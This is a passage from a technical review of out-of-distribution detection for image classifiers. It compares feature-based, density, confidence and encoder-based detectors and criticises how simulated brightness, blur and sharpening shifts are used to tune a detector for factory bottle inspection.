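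A detector on every layer also makes it possible to stop early. Wang and colleagues convert each layer's score into a probability by comparing it with the training images' scores, and stop processing an image once enough layers give it a probability above 0.99. Stopping after a single layer's flag would cause too many false alarms. If each of 13 layers independently flagged 1% of normal images, 12% of normal images would get at least one flag. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, early stopping saved about half of the computation on foreign images (98% for plain colours but 4% for LSUN) and left the average AUROC unchanged. A factory would save very little, since nearly all its images are normal and have to go through the whole network to get a label.

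### The case against a classifier's features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better layers and boundaries can't fix feature-based detection. These detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but the classifier's owner wants to know whether the image comes from a different source. An image from a different source can have features close to those of the training images if the classifier had no reason to learn what distinguishes the sources.

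The simplest demonstration uses three classes of CIFAR-10. An 18-layer ResNet learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur, legs and ears are enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so training never required features that separate cats from dogs, and their embeddings overlapped almost completely. All four classes come from CIFAR-10, so resizing artefacts can't help or hurt detection.

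To measure how common the problem is, Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet: two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a grid of patches). For each foreign dataset, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and foreign features and tested it on new ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector never has such labels. The oracle still made errors, especially on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of ImageNet-style photographs from categories outside the usual thousand. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error" and conclude that no detector using these features can avoid it.

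That conclusion is a little too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary, while an OC-SVM with a narrow kernel could also flag foreign features in a gap between normal ones. But a flat boundary in hundreds of dimensions is very flexible, and the oracle was trained on examples of exactly the foreign images it had to detect, so it would be surprising if a one-class detector beat it.

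Even when the features contain the necessary information, most of them may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the ID and foreign features together, which replaces the original columns with components ordered by how much the data vary along them. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

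Irrelevant columns hurt detection so much because their ordinary variation hides the change in the relevant column. In the earlier example, where a single column shifts by 4 standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.64 with 512 columns and 0.88 with 32.

It is hard to know which components to keep. For one of the ViTs, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Choosing components this way requires foreign images, which a builder may not have, and the components chosen may be wrong for other kinds of foreign images.

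A partial remedy needs only normal images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, fitted PCA to only the training features and rebuilt each new feature vector from the main components before scoring it. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, though the improved version still didn't rank among the best detectors. On their ViTs, several of the best detectors scored an image by what the main components leave out. The directions that hurt one detector can therefore be the most useful evidence for another, much as Li and colleagues argue.

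They also tested several popular fixes. One was to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some networks with Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Training the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers improved detection of most unfamiliar classes, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes that merely looked different. That loss could outweigh the benefit in a factory where flickering lamps change how familiar objects look.

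### Encoders that never saw the labels

The obvious response is to use features from a network that was never trained on the classifier's labels. Training a general encoder doesn't reward discarding the difference between cats and dogs, and CLIP presumably had to represent that difference to match photographs with their captions.

The driving benchmark of Keser and colleagues tests this idea, although it appeared before the critique and so isn't a direct response to it. Its normal images are street scenes from Cityscapes. One set of foreign images, Lost and Found, shows real obstacles on roads in similar conditions. For the other, researchers used a generative model to paint unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes images. Keser and colleagues fitted the same detectors to each encoder's features: the OC-SVM, cosine similarity to the average training vector, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of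 bell-shaped distributions), and a normalizing flow. The flow is a neural network that transforms the features into a standard normal distribution through reversible steps, which makes it possible to compute their density.

| Encoder and foreign images | Similarity to mean | OC-SVM | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (ResNet), real obstacles | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
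| DINOv2 (large), real obstacles | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Grounding DINO (base), real obstacles | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| CLIP (ResNet), painted objects | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 (large), painted objects | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Grounding DINO (base), painted objects | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The choice of detector hardly mattered for the CLIP encoder, except that the flow did worse on real obstacles. It mattered much more for Grounding DINO, an encoder trained to locate objects that match a written description. An OC-SVM on its features was close to guessing on the painted objects, while a flow on the same features was almost perfect. So an embedding can contain the information needed for detection even when a simple boundary can't use it. For DINOv2 on real obstacles, however, similarity to the mean beat every more elaborate method.

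Pretraining also made a clear difference. Keser and colleagues used a flow to compare Grounding DINO with a network of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet labels. Grounding DINO raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 on real obstacles and from 0.91 to 0.99 on painted objects. Detectors attached to a network trained on Cityscapes itself did much worse on the real obstacles. One based on the spread of the network's output probabilities scored 0.60, nearest neighbours scored 0.68, and the best, which uses gradients, scored 0.80. This last comparison may overstate the encoders' advantage, because the Cityscapes network labels every pixel, while most of the competing detectors were developed for networks that label whole images, where the surrounding road interferes less with detecting a small obstacle.

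The near-perfect result on painted objects also calls for some caution, because the detectors may be picking up traces of the editing. Ramos and colleagues showed that encoders can retain invisible traces of compression and sharpening, and painting an object into a photograph could leave similar traces. The best AUROC on real obstacles, 0.96, is a safer guide to detection performance.

Li and colleagues had already tested larger and more broadly trained networks. The largest was a DINOv2 encoder pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. This seems to limit the case for broad pretraining rather than refute it. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining generally helps, and an oracle AUROC approaching 0.95 would satisfy many users.

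They also found, more worryingly for a factory, that detection improved sharply when networks had trained on the full ImageNet collection before learning the usual thousand categories, while accuracy on the known classes barely changed. The full collection includes the categories in ImageNet-OOD, so these networks had already seen the "foreign" categories. The same effect may explain part of general encoders' success, since pictures of animals, furniture and things lying on roads are common on the internet. Keser and colleagues selected encoders without leakage of the test data, but that presumably rules out only the test photographs themselves, not other pictures of the same kinds of object. Close-ups of holes in glass bottles are much rarer online, so a CLIP encoder's results on road obstacles may not carry over to such images.

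### Likelihood, reconstruction and the VAE

Li and colleagues argue that the probability density a generative model gives an image is also the wrong quantity for detecting foreign images. Generative models learn to model the images themselves without labels, and a builder could use one to flag any image with a low density. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is foreign is proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of x under the ID model in their notation, and p(x | OOD) can't be determined from p(x) alone.

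Their example has a single column. Normal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign values follow the same curve centred on 2. Suppose the model is also a bell curve of the same width, centred on m. With m = 0, the model describes the normal data perfectly, but it gives −2 the same density as 2, although −2 is much more likely to be a normal value. The AUROC is 0.86. If m is a huge negative number, the model describes the normal data very poorly, but its density falls steadily as the value rises, which correctly ranks values from most to least likely to be normal. The AUROC is 0.92, the best any score can achieve here.

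With real images, too, models that fitted the normal data better could be worse at detecting foreign images. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ImageNet features, with one cluster for each class, and degraded its covariance matrix in stages. At each stage, the model fitted normal images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. They also trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. Beyond a certain point, flows that fitted the faces better were worse at detecting the foreign images. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet performed acceptably on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because it could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

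Part of the difficulty is that density reflects irrelevant distinctions. Li and colleagues imagine a normal dataset with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat, so dogs look far more foreign, even though both are normal. The detector needs a coarser description that keeps only the relevant differences, and choosing one requires some idea of which differences will be relevant.

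Li and colleagues didn't test VAEs, but the argument applies to them directly when the OOD score is the VAE's own loss, because that loss is an upper bound on the negative log density (if the reconstruction term is itself a log-probability). It applies less directly to the design of Abbassi and colleagues, whose isolation forest uses the VAE's latent features and not its loss, so the detector can still be accurate when the density is misleading.

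Denouden and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that latent features can help, at least with plain autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as foreign. Adding the latent Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.916 to 0.946 for nines, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for fives.

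When the normal digit was 2, the combined score's AUROC also fell as the number of latent features increased, from 0.94 with 64 features to 0.87 with 128 and 0.66 with 512. This gives some support for using 64 latent features in the bottle embedding, although handwritten digits are a much easier subject than glass.

### Confidence scores on the same tests

A confidence score costs almost nothing, so an embedding has to beat it to be worth the trouble. The maximum softmax probability is the oldest such score but no longer the best. It gives raw scores of 2 and 0 the same 88% confidence as 12 and 10. The energy score keeps the overall level by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

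log Σ exp(f_k)

where f_k is the raw score for class k. It gives 2.1 in the first case and 12.1 in the second, and a detector flags images with low values.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with feature-based ones on four combinations of dataset and network. Its AUROCs are averages over several foreign datasets, mostly textures, scenes and house numbers for CIFAR-100, and textures, scenes, plants and animals for ImageNet. ViM, in the last row, combines the energy score with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main components of the training features.

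| Score | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ViT | ImageNet, ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.919 | 0.874 |
| Energy | 0.802 | 0.790 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.822 | 0.962 | 0.913 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.916 | 0.853 | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| ViM | 0.925 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.931 |

On the two convolutional networks (DenseNet and WideResNet), detectors that use features clearly outperform scores based only on the classifier's outputs. With DenseNet, the softmax score accepted 79% of foreign images at the FPR95 threshold, while ViM accepted only 29%. On the ViTs, this advantage mostly disappears. The energy score matches ViM and outperforms the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues' own detector did best on several of these tests when it could also train on foreign images. When trained without them, it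 did slightly worse than the energy score on both ViTs.

Li and colleagues point out that a classifier can have low confidence on a normal image because it is unsure which label is right. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled things at once, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also have high confidence on a foreign image that strongly resembles one known class. All the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tried were near chance on the "striped" class in Textures. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign images at the FPR95 threshold.

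Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how closely their foreign images resemble the training images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using networks trained in several ways. They sorted the foreign datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's embedding space. They ranked the detectors with risk-coverage measures, which track errors among the accepted images as the threshold changes, and looked for groups of top detectors whose results were statistically indistinguishable.

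For the convolutional network, VGG-13, the energy score and the largest raw class score performed best on near images. As the images became more foreign, scores based on the geometry of the features, such as closeness to class averages or decision boundaries, performed better. For ViTs, the best scores were mostly based on reconstruction from principal components or on what those components miss. No detector was best in every case. The 22 detectors tested did not include an OC-SVM or an isolation forest.

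A small change in the features can greatly affect how well the Mahalanobis distance works. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only the direction counts. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on ViTs, but rarely ranked among the leaders on these smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more than any other, against 6% for the ordinary version. This weakens the old evidence against the method, such as its last place in the 2020 test, which did not rescale the features.

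Since the best detector depends on the network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which would work best without using any foreign images. They measured how tightly the training features cluster around their class averages and how well those averages line up with the classifier's weights. They used these measurements on VGG-13 networks to learn to recommend a shortlist of about eight detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This test is lenient because someone still has to pick one detector from the shortlist. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the recommended shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size.

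### What a change of dataset tests

Two datasets differ in their classes, but also in camera, framing, compression and resizing, and a detector can get a high AUROC by picking up any of these differences. Keser and colleagues, for example, tested detectors trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the Cityscapes images, several detectors accepted none of the Indian ones. The Indian images contain unfamiliar vehicles, but they also differ in light, road surface and camera, so we can't tell from this result which differences the detectors used.

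Drift on a production line has a narrower cause, because the camera, the background and the product stay the same while one lamp fades or one new defect appears. Tests with unseen classes from the same collection are closer to the case of a new defect. Detectors do worst on these tests, as with the dogs at 0.537 and the OC-SVM on unseen ImageNet classes. A high AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will notice a hole in a bottle. A poor result is more informative, because if features can't separate species of animal, there is little reason to trust them to detect small marks in glass unless a test on glass shows otherwise.

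Dataset swaps also make false alarms look more predictable than they are. The ID test images are usually a random sample of the same collection as the training images, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a detector flags harmless changes, such as a dusty lens or a new batch of packaging.

A factory can run the stricter test on its own pictures. The builder removes every image of one known defect from the training set, retrains the classifier and the detector, and counts how many of the removed images the detector flags. Repeating this for each defect shows which defects the embedding can represent without training on them. The samples will often be small. With 30 removed images and a true detection rate of 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 65% and 95%.

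## Testing a detector on simulated shifts

Builders usually test a detector against bad light or poor focus by altering ordinary images with software. A factory can hold back images of a known defect for testing, but it has no images of a lamp failure that hasn't happened yet. With simulated changes, builders know exactly what was altered and by how much, and they can also check whether the detector flags harmless changes.

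Abbassi and colleagues build their method around the distinction between moderate and harmful simulated shifts. The detector should accept a moderate shift, because the classifier ought to cope with it, and reject a harmful one. They use both kinds to choose the embedding size and then the detector.

### Blurring, brightening and sharpening

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve, and the strength of the blur is set by the curve's standard deviation, σ, measured in pixels.

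Brightening multiplies every pixel value by a factor β and caps the result at 255. At β = 3, every value above 85 reaches 255, so a mid-grey bottle and a white background become the same white.

Sharpening makes a blurred copy and exaggerates the difference between the original and the copy. The strength is s, where 0 gives the blurred copy and 1 gives the original. The formula that fits this description is

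sharpened = blurred + s × (original − blurred)

Suppose a pixel has the value 102 in the original and 100 in the blurred copy. It becomes 110 with s = 5 and 140 with s = 20. With s = 100 the formula gives 300, which the program cuts to 255.

Abbassi and colleagues sorted the strengths of the simulated shifts, starting from values common in data augmentation, which means training a classifier on altered copies of images so that it learns to tolerate the changes. Experts then compared images before and after each change and checked that the information needed for the label remained.

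| Change | Moderate | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, β | 1.5 and 1.8 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Sharpness, s | 5 and 20 | 100 and 500 |
| Blur on stick prints, σ | 2 and 3 | 5 and 10 |
| Blur on bottles, σ | 0.8 and 1 | 5 and 10 |

The moderate blurs differ by product, presumably because blur hides a thin crack in glass sooner than a missing piece of a logo. The sharpening values are oddly high. At s = 20, a barely visible difference of 2 becomes an obvious difference of 40, which is too large to call moderate. At s = 100, camera noise alone would turn smooth surfaces into black and white specks. Almost any detector should catch that, so the harmful set is easier to detect than it sounds.

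### Choosing the forest

The selection has four steps.

1. Fit an isolation forest to the embeddings of the original training images only.
2. Score the moderate and harmful copies with it.
3. Record the share of moderate copies it accepts and the share of harmful copies it rejects.
4. Repeat with other settings, and keep the forest that does best on both.

The search covers three settings: the share of training images used for each tree (10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points), the share of columns used for each tree (10% to 100%, in steps of 10 points), and the contamination (0.01 to 0.36, in steps of 0.05). This gives 9 × 10 × 8 = 720 combinations.

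Tuning the contamination parameter on simulated images also affects how many ordinary images the detector flags. At the highest value in the grid, it would flag more than a third of the training images. A builder could instead set the false alarm rate first, using held-out original images, and then use the simulated images only to compare isolation forests.

Accepting moderate shifts conflicts with rejecting harmful ones. One forest might accept 95% of the moderate copies and reject 70% of the harmful ones, while another might accept 80% and reject 90%. The better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is, and Abbassi and colleagues give no rule for choosing. They also don't report the winning settings or any acceptance and rejection rates on the simulated images, so we can't tell how well the chosen forest did.

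They also don't specify which original images they altered for this step. A slightly brightened copy of a training image has an embedding close to one used to build the forest, so the forest is more likely to accept that copy than to accept an equally brightened image of a new bottle. Altering only held-out images avoids this problem.

An isolation forest is also poorly suited to separating moderate shifts from harmful ones, because its score stops rising once a feature passes the edge of its training range. If brightening by 1.8 already pushes a bottle's histogram past that edge in most buckets, brightening by 3 adds little to the score, so no threshold will accept the milder shift and reject the stronger one. A distance-based score might do better, but Abbassi and colleagues tested only the forest.

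### What the dispersion figures measure

To choose the embedding, Abbassi and colleagues measured how far apart the original and altered images lie. They pair every original embedding u with every altered embedding v, find the column in which the two differ most, and average that difference:

dispersion = average over all pairs (u, v) of max_k |u_k − v_k|

(Their printed formula also takes a maximum over the originals, which doesn't fit their description of the measure as an average.)

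| Embedding | Stick prints, moderate | Stick prints, harmful | Bottles, moderate | Bottles, harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 latent features | 1.64 | 1.95 | 4.01 | 4.49 |
| 128 latent features | 1.56 | 1.81 | 2.80 | 2.98 |
| 256 latent features | 1.44 | 1.85 | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| 512 latent features | 1.38 | 1.67 | 2.13 | 2.43 |
| 1,024 latent features | 1.45 | 1.73 | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| Histogram, bucket size 10 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
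| Histogram, bucket size 20 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Histogram, bucket size 30 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Harmful shifts give a larger dispersion than moderate ones in all 16 comparisons, as they should. Abbassi and colleagues state the opposite in their text, evidently by mistake. They conclude that larger embeddings separate the images less well, so they chose the smallest sizes. But the decline isn't steady, because the latent figures rise again between 512 and 1,024 features.

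Dispersion ignores how much the originals differ from each other, so a high value doesn't show that an embedding separates altered images from originals. Suppose an embedding has one column, the originals follow a standard normal distribution in it, and the alteration has no effect on it. Two random images still differ by 1.13 on average, so the dispersion is 1.13. With 64 such columns, all independent, the dispersion is about 3.7. A completely collapsed VAE would also reach 3.7 if the program sampled its latent vectors, although they would carry no information. Only 2 of the 20 latent values in the table are higher.

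The measure also depends on the units of each column, which make no difference to the isolation forest.

Narrower histogram buckets tend to lower the dispersion because they divide the same change among more buckets. If an alteration removes 40% of an image's pixels from one bucket, and those pixels were spread evenly across it, splitting the bucket in two reduces the largest change to 20%. The finer histogram still contains all the information in the coarser one, so the fall from 0.51 to 0.36 is not evidence that it detects shifts less well.

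Comparing moderate with harmful shifts is more informative, since the spread among the originals affects both figures. With 64 latent features, the harmful figure is 19% above the moderate one for stick prints and 12% above it for bottles. With the coarsest histogram, the gaps are 61% and 70%. So the histogram seems to reflect the strength of these particular changes much better than the latent features do. By this measure, 64 isn't clearly the best number of latent features either, since the gap is 28% with 256 features for stick prints and 16% with 1,024 for bottles.

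A more direct test would run the detector at each embedding size and compute its AUROC for separating held-out originals from harmful copies. Random guessing would score 0.5 regardless of the units, the number of columns or the spread among the originals.

### What the simulated images leave out

Every stage of the design uses the same three alterations, from pretraining the VAE to choosing the forest's settings. A VAE trained to reconstruct blurred and brightened images may respond more to these changes than to ones absent from its training, so success on the simulated images would be weak evidence that the detector works on other shifts.

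In the method's defence, the forest itself trains only on originals, and choosing among 720 forests leaves limited room to tailor a forest to three alterations. The choice also needs some criterion. The theorems rule out a guarantee of detection without an assumption about foreign images, and here the assumption is at least explicit. The images from the two production lines were not used in the selection, so they provide an independent check.

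Still, the simulations cover little of what can go wrong. Every brightness factor is above 1, so they don't include a fading lamp. They also omit colour casts, noise and a camera knocked out of position. Most importantly, none of them resembles the new defect, the open mark in the glass, so a forest could accept every moderate copy and reject every harmful one, yet miss every bottle with that defect.

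Using one score for both kinds of shift makes this worse. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, for nearly any single score, there are two foreign distributions whose scores are distributed exactly like those of normal images, so no test based on that score alone can tell any of the three apart. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, several detectors separated foreign images from normal ones well, but the scores of different kinds of foreign image overlapped heavily. If a bottle brightened by 1.8 and a bottle with a hole in it get the same score, a threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second. Tuning a detector to tolerate moderate shifts can therefore make it miss some defects.

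Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that such alterations are unrealistic, and they relied on experts to choose sensible ones. But multiplying stored pixel values by even a sensible brightness factor doesn't reproduce the other changes that can occur when a camera takes a brighter picture. Raising the sensor's sensitivity (ISO) may add noise, keeping the shutter open longer blurs anything that moves, and opening the aperture wider leaves less of the scene in focus.

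In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created distribution shifts with a real camera. They displayed 2,000 photographs from TinyImageNet on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, at many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Some lost so much detail that no classifier could be expected to label them.

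Baek and colleagues then scored these images with ViM, ODIN and the maximum softmax probability. All three clearly separated the ordinary photographs from Textures, but the scores of the rephotographed images covered the whole range between those two groups. Counting them all as normal, or all as foreign, would therefore produce many errors. The result also suggests that a detector's success on unfamiliar textures does little to predict how it will score a badly exposed image of a familiar object.

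A screen gives off its own light, so it is a poor substitute for an object under a lamp. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, that uses printed images under six lighting conditions. A factory can do better still by photographing the objects themselves. For example, someone could photograph each of fifty bottles with the production camera while the lamp is dimmed, the exposure changed and the lens slightly out of focus. The labels are known, and the images contain the line's real noise and reflections. This removes most of the doubt about simulated light, but it doesn't help with unknown defects.

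### Where moderate ends

Experts can judge whether a person could still label an altered image, but the classifier may fail at a milder or more severe alteration than a person would. Baek and colleagues found that the camera settings that gave the best predictions did not necessarily produce the images that looked best to people. The experts' two groups also leave some alterations unclassified. For example, the experts accepted brightening by 1.8 and rejected brightening by 2.5, but did not decide about 2.1.

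In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) use the classifier's accuracy to decide whether corrupted images should count as normal or foreign. They used 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and compression, at five strengths each. They first tried treating all the corrupted CIFAR-100 images as foreign during training, which improved detection of other foreign images but cut the network's accuracy on normal ones from 79.2% to 76.6%. Treating them all as normal also reduced accuracy. They argue that this happens because some of the corrupted images still show their subject and others don't.

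So they placed each of the 75 combinations on a scale from normal to foreign, without needing an expert to set the boundary. They trained a classifier on clean images, ran it on the corrupted ones, and used its accuracy on each combination as the target confidence for training a new network. If the first classifier labels 60% of images correctly after a certain blur, the new network should assign 60% probability to the right class for images with that blur and divide the other 40% equally among the remaining classes. A light blur then counts as nearly normal and a heavy one as nearly foreign.

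An inspection team can use the same idea for testing, without retraining. The engineers on the two production lines required a validation F1 score of at least 90% before trying a classifier there, which suggests treating a shift strength as harmful if it pushes the classifier's F1 below 90%. Suppose a builder brightened held-out bottle images step by step and got these results (the figures are invented).

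| Brightness factor | Classifier's F1 | Images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 93% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 7% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 10% |
| 2.1 | 78% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 3.0 | 52% | 95% |

This detector correctly accepts at least 90% of the moderate copies and correctly rejects at least 80% of the harmful ones. But at a brightness factor of 2.1, where the classifier is already unreliable, it still accepts 85% of the images. A test at only the four original factors would miss this.

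The curve shows average behaviour at each strength, not which individual images the classifier gets wrong. The builder also has to draw a separate curve for each product and each classifier, and redraw it after retraining, because the border moves when a classifier learns to handle bright images.

### Testing on unfamiliar corruptions

Anyone who uses blur to choose a detector should test it on something other than blur. Techapanurak and colleagues show that the type of corruption can matter a lot, at least when it is part of the training. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, they retrained their network using each of 15 corruption types separately and measured the share of foreign images it caught when the threshold accepted 95% of normal ones. An ordinary network caught 25%. The retrained networks caught between 26% and 78%, and the best result came from elastic distortion, which warps the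 image like rubber. Using all 15 types together gave 86%.

The same dependence appears in anomaly detection, where many methods learn from artificially altered normal images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warns that the alterations need to match the process that creates real anomalies, or they can make detection worse. In *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) note that builders lack labelled anomalies on which to tune the alterations. Their method instead adjusts the alterations until the altered training images resemble unlabelled validation images. It improved detection of subtle industrial defects, among other things. A factory could collect such validation images with its own cameras, but if drift is rare, few of them will contain it.

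Testers should reserve some kinds of shift for the final test and not use them to make any choices about the detector. Zhang and colleagues do this with classes in OpenOOD, where the unfamiliar classes used for tuning never appear in the final test. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes further by tuning detectors on images of unfamiliar classes and then testing them, without retuning, on computer-generated images and on images altered to fool the classifier.

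With the three alterations used for the bottles, a builder could choose the embedding and the forest using only blur and sharpness, test them on brightness, and then repeat the process with each of the other two alterations held out. The VAE's pretraining must also exclude the held-out alteration. Holding out brightness is the most demanding of the three tests because blurring and sharpening are closely related: at s = 0, the sharpening formula blurs the image. The builder should also report results for each alteration separately, because *TASTE* (2026) found large differences in detection between types of corruption, and an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

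### When corrupted images count as normal

Abbassi and colleagues want a detector to reject badly corrupted images, but in the full-spectrum setting of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues want it to accept them if they show a known class, while still flagging unfamiliar classes. For ImageNet, the normal test images therefore include 10,000 images sampled evenly from 15 types of corruption at five strengths. They also include drawings and other renditions of known objects, and a newer set of photographs of the same thousand categories.

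Detectors do much worse on this test. For most of them, the AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than ten percentage points. With maximum softmax probability as the score, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The smallest drop was from 0.73 to 0.66, for MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related categories. The scores apparently respond to corruption as well as to unfamiliar content, so detectors mistake corrupted images of dogs for images of unfamiliar objects.

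Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't flag every blurry image, because a classifier that withholds its answer on all of them gains nothing from being able to recognise blurry dogs. However, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts take images beyond what the classifier can handle, and that the detector should then flag them and discard the classifier's label. It adds that medical developers often can't collect training images that cover every artefact.

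The benchmark's own figures support the second view. The standard ImageNet classifier labels 76% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 54% of the full-spectrum ones. The benchmark counts a flag on any full-spectrum image as a false alarm, including the 46% that the classifier gets wrong. Part of the fall in AUROC may therefore come from detectors flagging images that the classifier mislabeled. The fall still partly reflects a weakness in the detectors, since a good one would also accept the corrupted images that the classifier gets right.

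Making the classifier more robust helps with both problems. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, accuracy on the full-spectrum images rose to 57%. The near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a feature-based detector, rose from 0.61 to 0.70, the best result in this setting, but the same combination made no difference on far-OOD images. Another approach is to adjust the network's internal activations before computing the score. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several such methods on full-spectrum tests, and ASH, an older method, outperformed the one the paper proposed.

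*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses a third arrangement, in which both the normal and the foreign test images are corrupted at the highest strength. The detector can't use corruption to tell which images are foreign, so it has to recognise unfamiliar content despite it. This arrangement comes closest to the bottle case, where a new defect appeared while the lighting was also wrong. Abbassi and colleagues could have tested for that by holding out a known defect and brightening the images of both ordinary bottles and bottles with that defect.

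### A detector that ignores mild changes

A November 2026 test shows how an encoder's training can determine where moderate shifts become harmful. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet without labels. The training pulls together the embeddings of cropped and altered views of the same image. It also makes the lengths of all embeddings follow a known distribution, centred near 16 for embeddings with 256 columns. The training penalises disagreement between views more when their embeddings are long, so the network learns to give short embeddings to images whose views are hard to match.

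The detector flags images whose embeddings have a small norm. In principle it needs no calibration images, because the threshold for any chosen false alarm rate follows from the known distribution. Das and Chaudhari measured its AUROC on corrupted ImageNet photographs, using the uncorrupted photographs as the normal images.

| Corruption | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 0.50 |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 0.76 |
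| Contrast cut to half | 0.50 |
| Contrast cut to a tenth | 0.76 |
| Each 4 × 4 block of pixels averaged | 0.90 |
| Each 8 × 8 block of pixels averaged | 0.99 |

The detector catches strong corruptions but can't distinguish mildly blurred or low-contrast images from untouched ones. It also detected images from other fields, with AUROCs of 0.82 for chest X-rays and 0.95 for retina scans, so the score has some use even though it misses mild changes. Das and Chaudhari suggest that the encoder's training explains these misses. Half of the training views had a blur with σ between 0.1 and 2, and most had random changes of brightness, contrast and colour. The encoder learned to give these views similar embeddings, so a detector that uses only the embedding has little information about such changes.

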